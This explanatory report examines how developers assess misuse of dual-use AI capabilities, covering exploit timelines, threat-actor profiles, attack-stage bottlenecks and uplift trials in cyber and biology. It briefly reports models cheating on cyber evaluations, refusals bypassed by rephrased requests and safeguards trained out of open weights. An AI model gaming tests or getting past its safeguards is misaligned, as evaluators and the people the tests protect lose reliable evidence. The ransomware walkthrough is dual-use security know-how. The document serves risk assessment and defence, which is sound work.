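# Assessing Misuse Pathways and Exploitation Timelines for Dual-Use AI Capabilities

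## What a misuse assessment tries to find out

A misuse assessment is a study of how people could deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, how likely they are to succeed, and how bad the result would be. Developers need one most for dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that can be used both to protect and to harm. Most recent examples come from software security, where defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, and a criminal running the same search could have found the same flaws.

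Suppose a developer tests a new model by giving it a fix that a software maker has just published. The model works out which flaw the fix repairs and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. Anthropic was in this position in 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in just under an hour. A developer with such a result can keep the model to itself, give access to people who defend software, sell access with filters in place, or publish the model for anyone to download. Most of the information it needs to choose between these options is about things other than the model.

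### The three questions

The choice turns on three questions: by which routes harm could come, how soon, and what stands in the way.

An exploit that works on a test machine does no harm until someone finds computers running the flawed version, gets the exploit onto them undetected, and uses the access to, for example, steal records or lock files for ransom. This sequence of steps, for a particular actor, is a misuse pathway. A state intelligence service and a pair of teenagers may start from the same exploit but need very different help to finish, so an assessment has to specify whose pathway it describes. Testing the model alone cannot show whether an exploit would lead to harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, makes this point at the outset.

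Timing matters because most defences need time to work. A software fix protects only the computers that have installed it, and people need to receive a warning while they can still act on it.

Most obstacles to misuse depend on people other than the AI developer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages in which a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and then wider damage occurs. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write personalised deceptive emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells what he finds to a foreign state. The developer can act on the first two stages through what it trains into the model and who it gives access to. After that, the manufacturer has to train its staff, restrict access to sensitive files, or even plant false documents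 among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI systems to protect less over time, because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper and more organisations can then build the same capability.

### Kinds of disclosure

The exploitation timeline starts at disclosure, when outsiders can first learn about or use a capability or flaw. Disclosure takes several forms, and each gives an adversary something different.

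A zero-day is a flaw that outsiders know of or attack while the maker has no fix. Afterwards it is an N-day, meaning that the public knows of it or the maker has repaired it, but it stays open on every computer that lacks the fix. Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the program before and after to learn where the flaw is. Working back from the change to the mistake, and then developing an exploit, used to be slow work for specialists.

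A paper or demonstration shows that something is possible and often reveals part of the method. An adversary still has to build the tool or wait for somebody to release one. That wait may be short. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI agents have done on real software, finds that models anyone can download followed closed systems within months in discovering flaws and confirming that they are real. Defenders can use such an interval, known as the adaptation buffer, to prepare.

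With hosted access, an adversary can use a capability without possessing it. The model runs on the developer's computers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. These controls can fail. NIST warns that models that refuse harmful requests will often comply if an adversary rephrases them, and in security work a harmful request may look exactly like a harmless one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that searching code for flaws is not in itself misuse, so a developer who monitors every request still has to guess at its purpose. One response is managed access, which is limited to selected or verified users. Anthropic gave chosen partners access to Mythos Preview on this basis.

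Releasing a model's weights gives away the capability itself. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it acquired in training. The developer cannot recall the copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for such models, says they come with "no undo button". Nor does the developer see by default what people do with the copies. Kapoor and colleagues add that it cannot stop users from training the safeguards away. Users still need suitable hardware and some skill. Weights can also become public against the developer's will. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet a week after Meta had made it available to researchers on request.

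An attack like the one on Firefox requires a published fix and a model that can understand it. Software makers decide when to publish fixes and AI developers decide who gets access to their models, so neither can assess the danger alone.

### What the model adds

Uplift is how much an AI system improves an actor's chance, speed or scale of success. Marginal risk is narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A novice may gain a good deal by learning a technique from a new model, but if he could have learned it from an existing free model, the release has added almost no marginal risk, and his use of the model counts little against releasing it.

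Anthropic's test allowed a comparison of this kind. Starting from 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, while Anthropic's best public model produced two with its safeguards switched off. Many assessments lack such a comparison. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven misuse studies and judged six too incomplete to show that open-weight models added any risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes much the same criticism of current evaluations.

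### The attacker's time and the defender's time

The question of how soon comes down to a subtraction. Let Ta be the time an adversary needs, which is the time until the adversary has the capability (Tc) plus the time to build an attack with it (Tb). Let Td be the time until most targets have protection, counted from the same day. Then:

Ta = Tc + Tb

Period of exposure = Td − Ta if Td is greater than Ta, and otherwise zero

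The numbers in this example are invented. On day 0, a software maker publishes a fix, and 90% of computers will have it by day 40. A criminal group could build an attack by hand in 45 days. An AI developer plans to release a model on day 10, and with this model the group would need two days.

| Case | Ta (days) | Td (days) | Exposure (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group works by hand | 45 | 40 | 0 |
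| Group uses the new model, released on day 10 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Same model, released on day 30 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Model released on day 10, most computers fixed by day 20 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Group uses a rival's free model instead | 15 | 40 | 25 |

Delaying the model's release by 20 days reduces exposure as much as installing the fix 20 days sooner, but only while the group has no alternative to the model. Once a rival's free model lets the group finish on day 15, the new release adds only three days of exposure (28 instead of 25), so delaying it can prevent at most those three days. Faster installation still helps, whichever model the group uses. When capable models are available to everyone, Tc is zero for each new fix, and only the time needed to build the attack delays the adversary.

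Ta and Td are distributions, and treating them as single dates hides much of the danger. Ta differs between adversaries, since some have a capable model on the first day and others wait months for one. It also differs between flaws. Mythos Preview took roughly 12 hours to produce its eight Firefox exploits and produced none for the other ten fixes. An assessor also has to consider the fastest adversary, not only the typical one. If 20 groups work independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of finishing by day 10 (invented figures again), the chance that at least one finishes by then is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

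Td varies at least as widely. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. For client software in enterprises, Lbath and colleagues cite a figure of more than six months for a fix to reach 90 per cent of machines. Even then, a tenth of machines remain unpatched, and these may well include the hardest to update, such as medical devices with fixed maintenance windows.

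The fuller calculation uses two curves. Let A(t) be the probability that some adversary has a working attack by day t, and U(t) the share of targets still unprotected on day t. The expected exposure, in days per target, is the sum of A(t) × U(t) over all days. For example, a day when A is 0.3 and U is 0.4 adds 0.12 to the sum. Multiplying the two assumes that neither curve affects the other, which is only roughly true because an early attack can speed up the defence. Microsoft, for instance, issues fixes outside its monthly schedule for flaws that attackers are actively using.

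Ta also ends at a working exploit, before any harm occurs. Attackers need more time to deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and public records of attacks are less alarming than laboratory results. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of vulnerability records and found that, although the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, the time from disclosure to attack "has not shifted noticeably so far". This is probably partly because attackers outside Anthropic's circle of partners did not have Mythos Preview. If so, the records are weak evidence about what will happen once those attackers have a model as capable.

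While access to Mythos Preview was restricted, until its public release, Anthropic's partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, used it to find and fix flaws, which should leave attackers with fewer zero-days. But every published fix also discloses a flaw and starts a new count of Ta and Td. In June 2026 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws rated high or critical, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Administrators have to install the fixes with about the same staff as before, so Td could well lengthen just as Ta shortens.

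### Who makes the assessment, and when

Model developers do much of this work, because they have the model first and can test it with the safeguards off. They also have a commercial interest in the results. Lbath and colleagues note that many reports of capability come from the developers themselves, and that outsiders can often reach the most capable models only through interfaces the developers control. Government institutes provide a partial check. They run their own tests on frontier models, track how quickly open-weight models match them, and can draw on classified threat information that companies lack. Security researchers in universities and independent firms test safeguards and report what gets past them.

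An assessment can start before training, when the developer has no model to test. The developer must then use similar models already in use to estimate who might misuse the new one, through what steps, and with what result. Plans are still easy to change at this stage. Before release, the developer can measure what the finished model does and have experts try to get around its safeguards, ideally with as much time and money as a real adversary would have. After an incident, the developer uses evidence of actual misuse to revise its earlier estimates, and it strengthens the safeguards or cuts off access. Developers can't cut off access to a model once they have released its weights, so NIST suggests that a developer consider first offering the model as a hosted service for a time to see what people do with it.

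## Tracing routes from a capability to a harm

In 2021 the staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, prepared a talk for a Swiss conference on new technology and chemical weapons. The company's software proposed molecules as possible medicines and scored them higher for predicted effect on a disease and lower for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. In less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that passed the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that looked just as plausible. Urbina and colleagues, who described the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), admitted that they had been naive about how others might misuse their trade.

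The team made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have worked. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have needed ingredients, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to deliver the product. However, the people who knew the tool best had overlooked this route for years and found it only after a conference invitation prompted them to look.

### The procedure

A developer can make the search more systematic by working through seven steps:

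1. Name the harm.
2. Name the actor.
3. List the steps between them.
4. Mark what each step needs in skill, equipment, money, time and access.
5. Find the bottleneck, which is the step that most limits how many actors can finish.
6. Ask which steps the AI system eases, compared with the tools the actor already has.
7. Look for routes that are not yet on the list.

Draft guidance from NIST advises developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a state would use automated flaw-finding differently. The developer then estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be, taking account of existing barriers such as controls on dangerous materials. NIST also suggests comparing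 past predictions with what earlier models led to. Developers need this comparison to know whether their profiles are any good.

The guidance is voluntary and seems never to have reached a final version. NIST published the second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and accepted further comments until 15 March. The end of that consultation is the latest event listed in Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. A note that Werner added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calls the guide an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

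### Naming the harm and the actor

Starting from the harm keeps the work manageable, because there are a limited number of ways to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom, while nobody can list everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. The harm has to be specific enough for an assessor to work backwards from it. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since knocking a website offline and stealing patient records take different skills.

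The actor needs to be described with the same precision, since "criminals" could mean a teenager with a laptop or an organisation with a payroll. Zhang's (2026) master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes for describing an actor, each with four or five tiers. The table shows the ends of each scale and two profiles on those scales: a criminal group, which is Zhang's example, and a state unit, which is invented for contrast.

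| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Criminal group of five | State intelligence unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Achieves what the field thought impossible | 3 of 5: builds tools and workflows around models | 4 of 5: modifies a model's weights |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | 2 of 5: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | 5 of 5 |
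| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 2 of 5: informal leader | 5 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | 3 of 4: its own purpose-built systems | 4 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million | 5 of 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 2 of 5: a day to a week | 5 of 5 |

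Zhang separates infrastructure from money because an actor can use existing infrastructure immediately, while money only lets him buy more later. An actor may also know about AI but not the harmful field, or the reverse. A microbiologist, for example, may never have run a model on her own computer.

The scales have some basis in evidence. Zhang's money scale starts from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The time scale has weaker support because it combines the planning time of terrorist attacks with the days intruders spend inside a network before someone detects them, and these are different parts of an operation. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both as rough proxies.

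The tiers are also hard to apply. Zhang describes the criminal group as having "intermediate" fluency with AI but codes it one tier above Intermediate. The group also rents its infrastructure, while its tier is for actors who own and control theirs. If Zhang, who devised the scheme, codes the group inconsistently, two developers could easily code the same group differently.

A larger gap is that the six attributes describe what an actor could do but not whether the actor wants to do it. NIST tells developers to also consider motivation, willingness and the number of such actors. An assessor needs all of these, since a capable group with no interest in attacking hospitals poses little risk to them. The scales also allow 12,500 combinations (five attributes have five tiers and one has four), so someone has to choose a handful worth studying, and the taxonomy gives no rule for choosing.

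### Listing the steps

In computer security, assessors can start from existing lists of steps. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker learns about the target (reconnaissance), builds the means of attack (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a flaw to break in (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), directs the compromised computers from outside (command and control) and carries out the aim of the attack (actions on objectives).

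MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, goes into more detail. It groups attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals, such as emailing a chosen person an infected attachment. An assessor can use the Kill Chain to order the steps and ATT&CK to find different ways of carrying out each one.

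An attacker can try many ways in and needs only one to work. Zhang repeats the common saying that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time, but this is true only of finding a way in. After choosing a route, the attacker has to get through every remaining stage, and the defender can stop him at any of them. The stages are therefore worth writing out even when an AI system has made one of them easy.

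### Finding the bottleneck

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used attack chains in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to ask where AI would make the most difference. They argue that complex attacks were out of reach of most groups because they required months of skilled work. If AI makes the most labor-intensive stages quick and easy, more groups can carry out the whole attack.

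"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" compares the task to measuring inflation. A statistician prices the same basket of goods every year, and an assessor can price the same basket of attacks as models improve. The researchers examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on real incidents, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing (deceptive messages), malware and zero-day attacks. For each type, they looked for the costly stages, and then for tests of whether a model could make those stages cheaper. The last step is to score how far the model lowers an attacker's costs.

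To check which stages of an attack are costly, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. The experts estimated how many days a median-skilled colleague would need to repeat each stage without AI, and what that colleague would have to buy. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

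| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they are presumably averages over all thirteen attacks. Suppose a model cuts the cost of weaponisation by 90 per cent and changes nothing else. On these averages, the whole attack becomes about 32 per cent cheaper, and reconnaissance becomes the largest remaining cost, at about 28 per cent of the new total. If the model also cuts the cost of reconnaissance by 90 per cent, the saving rises to about half of the original cost. An assessor who has found one bottleneck therefore has to look for the next one, because attackers will put their effort there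 once AI has removed the first.

These numbers are rough. For six of the thirteen attacks, only one expert estimated the costs, although a second commented on the estimates. A single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. The salary also affects the breakdown, since equipment and services would make up a larger share of the cost for a gang that pays its members far less.

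More importantly, effort is an imperfect measure of a bottleneck. A stage that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for a novice, however long he tries. It would look easy in the survey but still keep most people out. The survey is a useful starting point, but the assessor has to redo the estimate for the actor in question.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 challenges that had never been public. It solved 11. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, but in only about 6 per cent of attempts at exploiting flaws. Those scores are out of date, as the Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in 2026 show. They still show why an assessor should test more than one stage, because most evaluations at the time concentrated on exploitation, where this model was weakest. The framework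 is meant to show how much time or money an attacker would save, and a count of solved challenges does not measure that.

### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

The group of five from Zhang's example could harm a hospital by locking its files and demanding money to unlock them. In this scenario, Mozilla has just published a fix for a flaw in Firefox, and the hospital has not installed it. The last column gives examples of what attackers have tried to do with AI at each stage, from the records that Rodriguez and colleagues examined.

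| Stage | What the group has to do | What it needs | Attempted uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Choose a hospital and learn about its staff and systems | Time, public information | Researching an organisation's staff and infrastructure |
| Weaponisation | Turn the published fix into an exploit and combine it with ransomware | Specialist skill, or money to buy it | Adding functions to existing malware |
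| Delivery | Get an employee to open a harmful page | A convincing message that passes the filters | Writing more persuasive business emails |
| Exploitation | Use the flaw before the hospital installs the fix | A computer without the fix | Researching known flaws |
| Installation | Keep access after the first break-in | Knowledge of the hospital's security software | Installing a harmful plug-in unnoticed |
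| Command and control | Direct the compromised computers from outside | Servers that investigators cannot easily trace | Writing code for remote access to system logs |
| Actions on objectives | Find the important files, lock them and collect a ransom | Knowledge of the network, a way to get paid | Picking out sensitive documents in large collections |

The group knows the basic concepts of hacking but has little specialist expertise, so it probably cannot work out the flaw from the fix and write an exploit within a week. A model as capable as Mythos Preview could remove this weaponisation bottleneck, but the group would still depend on things the model may not supply, such as an employee who opens the page before the browser updates itself. AI might help with some of those as well. The records show attempts to use AI at every stage, but these did not necessarily succeed, and Google could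 see only part of what attackers do.

The chain in the table is also only one way to reach the hospital's files. The group might buy an exploit or log in with a stolen password. Suppose the password route costs $20,000 and a new model cuts the cost of the exploit route from $200,000 to $30,000 (all invented figures). The group will still use the password, so the model adds almost nothing to the risk of this harm, and an assessor who maps only the exploit route will overestimate that risk. If the hospital then requires a second proof of identity at login, the password route may close, and the cheaper exploit will matter much more. An assessor who mapped only the routes attackers use today will miss this.

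### One test result, two actors

In this example, both actors in the profile table have the same test result, the eight exploits that Mythos Preview wrote from 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours.

For the criminal group, this could decide whether the attack happens. The group lacks the skill that the model provides, and 12 hours fits into its week. It can also choose targets that suit the exploits it has, so the model's failure on the other ten fixes matters little. A cautious developer would next want to know whether people with this group's limited expertise could get the same exploits from the model and then deliver them.

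The state unit already employs people who can write exploits. It has months to work and may hold zero-days of its own. The model saves these experts time and lets them attack more targets at once, but it does not give them access they could not have gained without it. The model's failures matter more for this unit, because an intelligence service usually wants to get into a particular organisation and cannot simply switch to an easier one. To learn whether the model adds much for the unit, a developer would have to test it on flaws that the unit's own experts find hard.

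The actor's resources also affect how an assessor should count successes. Zhang asks whether a test should allow a model five attempts or a hundred. If the model succeeds in 2 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in five attempts and about 87 per cent in a hundred. An actor can easily check a hundred exploits by running them on a test machine, so the assessor should allow a hundred attempts if the actor can afford the computing. A developer that tests with a small budget will underestimate such an actor. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that success on cyber tasks rises with the amount of computation a model may use.

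Zhang's second example, from biology, is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone and has months to spend, less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. A model's high score on textbook biology questions is a poor guide to his chances of success, because he already knows the answers. For this case, Zhang suggests recruiting participants with real expertise and testing whether the model helps them plan. Calling both him and the criminal group "moderately capable" would hide the difference between them.

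### What developers write about actors and routes

Few developers publish profiles as specific as these. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve companies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Five of the twelve, including Anthropic, described no actor for cyberattacks, and four of those five described none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons either. Magic, a small developer of coding models, gave the most detailed description, of a malicious actor at the level of "a talented Computer Science undergrad" with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft described low-skilled actors and well-resourced experts, and OpenAI described "professional hackers".

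Zhang objects that several of these companies also promise realistic tests. Meta, for instance, wants to model competent adversaries and account for their money and access to equipment. Nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing whom it is supposed to represent. Companies may keep fuller profiles private, and there are reasons not to publish everything, but outsiders then have to trust that the tests are realistic. Outsiders have even less information about developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have mostly published no descriptions of this kind.

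*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an independent assessment, found similar gaps in the routes. It compared the same twelve companies' written safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. On risk modelling, which covers setting out how a capability could lead to harm, Meta received 41 per cent, xAI 31 per cent and the others between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta describes a scenario for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI lists five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were, which a quantitative risk model would need.

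Companies' policies do not always describe both the steps leading to a harm and the actor who would take them. Zhang found no description of an actor in xAI's policy, although xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling. Magic described its actor in detail but scored only 11 per cent overall. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

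Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with good internal practice scores badly if its document is vague, and a company can score well while ignoring its own document. They took their standard from industries with decades of experience, and no company reached 35 per cent overall. They work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati firm that came third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. Readers can more easily verify that the companies published no probabilities and that most gave no detailed scenarios, because the documents are public.

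### Routes missing from the list

The method's most serious weakness is that people build the lists from what has already happened. MITRE adds techniques to ATT&CK after observing them, and Rodriguez and colleagues prioritised attacks that were common in real incidents. Zhang criticises both the Kill Chain and ATT&CK for this, and proposes describing actors by their attributes partly for this reason. But Zhang's taxonomy has the same problem to some extent, because its tiers for organisation come from studies of terrorist groups whose members had to do all the work themselves. If a model can do the work of thirty specialists, a lone actor may achieve what used to take a structured organisation, and his tier will understate what he can do.

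Misuse is harder to anticipate with general-purpose models because, as NIST concedes, people can use them in fields their developers never considered. Urbina's team had a tool with only one purpose and still did not foresee what would happen when they reversed it. Working backwards from harms helps only with harms that somebody has thought of. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A list of routes has the same limit, since a route may be missing only because nobody looked for it.

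One response is to have more people look for routes to harm. NIST suggests giving experts access to unfinished versions of a model for open-ended experiments. They could start by asking, as Urbina's team did by accident, what happens if someone rewards the result that the tool should avoid. This costs little compared with training a model, and it doesn't rely on past attacks. But experts know their own fields best, and the right experts can be hard to find. Some of the knowledge needed to judge weapons risks is also secret.

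Red teams, which play the part of an attacker, are most useful for checking routes that are already on the list. If a team has less expertise, time or money than the actor it represents, the developer can compensate, for example by dividing the task into smaller pieces. NIST advises giving a team a clear goal, but a team with a fixed goal will rarely report a route to some other harm. To find new routes, a developer needs a separate exercise with no fixed goal, and companies have promised very little of this. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and that none scored above 10 per cent for feeding red-team findings back into its risk models.

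After release, developers can use reports of real misuse to correct their list of routes. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked NIST to include a way of reporting incidents, so that developers could track misuse they had not foreseen. It also wanted NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on where and how people use a model. This division is sensible because a developer can trace the predictable routes in advance, but should expect to learn about many of the others from reports. By the time a report arrives, however, someone has already attempted the misuse, and successful attackers have good reason not to reveal their methods.

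NIST tells developers to plan for adding new profiles and to revise their estimates when conditions outside the company change. For example, a hospital that starts requiring a second proof of identity changes the easiest route to its files even if the model stays the same. If a new route depends on an open-weight model, the developer can only warn the people who control the later steps, such as the hospital's administrators, and hope they have time to act.

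## Measuring how much a capability helps an attacker

Weaponisation is probably the hardest stage for the five criminals who want to lock a hospital's files, and a model might do it for them. An assessor can test this by letting the model attempt the task alone, asking experts to probe it, or giving it to some people and not others and comparing their results. These methods measure different things, and people often quote a result from one as if it came from another.

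### Three kinds of evidence

Automated tests cost the least. An evaluator gives the model a flawed program or a simulated network, lets it work unaided, and uses a script to check whether it reached the goal. Because anyone can rerun these tests on the next model, they are the main way to follow progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges labelled Easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on Medium and from 17 to 39 per cent on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

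A high score means that the model can do the task under test conditions. A person with little skill may still be unable to get the same result from it or manage the next step. Scores also rise with the computing budget, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the budget changes how fast the field appears to advance. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached the goal before counting a success.

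Unlike a scripted test, an expert red team can follow up on a surprising answer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) value red teaming for finding failures and proving that a dangerous capability exists. But an expert may get a good answer only because she knew what to ask and could spot the mistakes. Without a comparison group, evaluators cannot separate what the model added from what she already knew.

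A controlled trial makes that comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. As Gupta and colleagues recount, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this with 15 red-team cells that planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). With so few cells, the trial would probably have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from summer 2023. Such trials are expensive, and slow enough that the models tested are usually out of date when the results appear.

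### Choosing a baseline

All three methods need something to compare the model with. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues put marginal risk at the centre of the debate about open-weight models with a six-part framework. An assessor names the threat, establishes how much risk exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models add risk, considers how easy the added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. People often skip the parts about defence, although they can change the answer. For example, a phishing message written by a model still has to get past the same filters as one written by hand.

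The framework does not specify which existing tools to count. An assessor could compare a new model with a library and a search engine, with the best free model, or with the developer's own previous release. The search-engine comparison measures what AI adds in total, but it overstates what a new release adds if attackers already have other models. This comparison is also getting harder to set up, because search engines now show AI-written answers that researchers have to block.

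Comparing each model only with the previous one can understate the total increase in risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing some attack without AI, and each of four successive models multiplies that chance by 1.5. It rises to 3 per cent, then 4.5, 6.75 and about 10 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that its release increased the existing risk by only half, although the four together have multiplied it by about five. Assessors need the comparison with existing models to decide on a single release, and governments need the comparison with no AI to decide how much to spend on defence, so it makes sense for developers to report both.

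### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with practical biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and made them choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

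Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

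The interval is this wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI gave no help.

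Other measurements point to a modest benefit. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and about an 85 per cent probability that AI helped. This analysis makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

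The pooled estimate for the three central tasks was a ratio of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by those ratios would give about 9 and 15 per cent, so most novices would still fail. Whether the difference matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success could do.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants particularly struggled with molecular cloning, where the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised biology tools make fewer such errors. If those errors were what stopped people, a better model could raise the success rate abruptly. Users may also get better at using the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to one, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.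 But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case for frontier models. The result still gives assessors good reason to distrust written biology tests, on which the models had outperformed experts, as a measure of what novices can do in a laboratory.

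### A simulated company network

In cyber security the model can do the practical work itself, so an automated test comes closer to a real attack. AISI's Zero Energy, reported in December 2026, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, a model started with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division, and nobody had planted a route for it to find.

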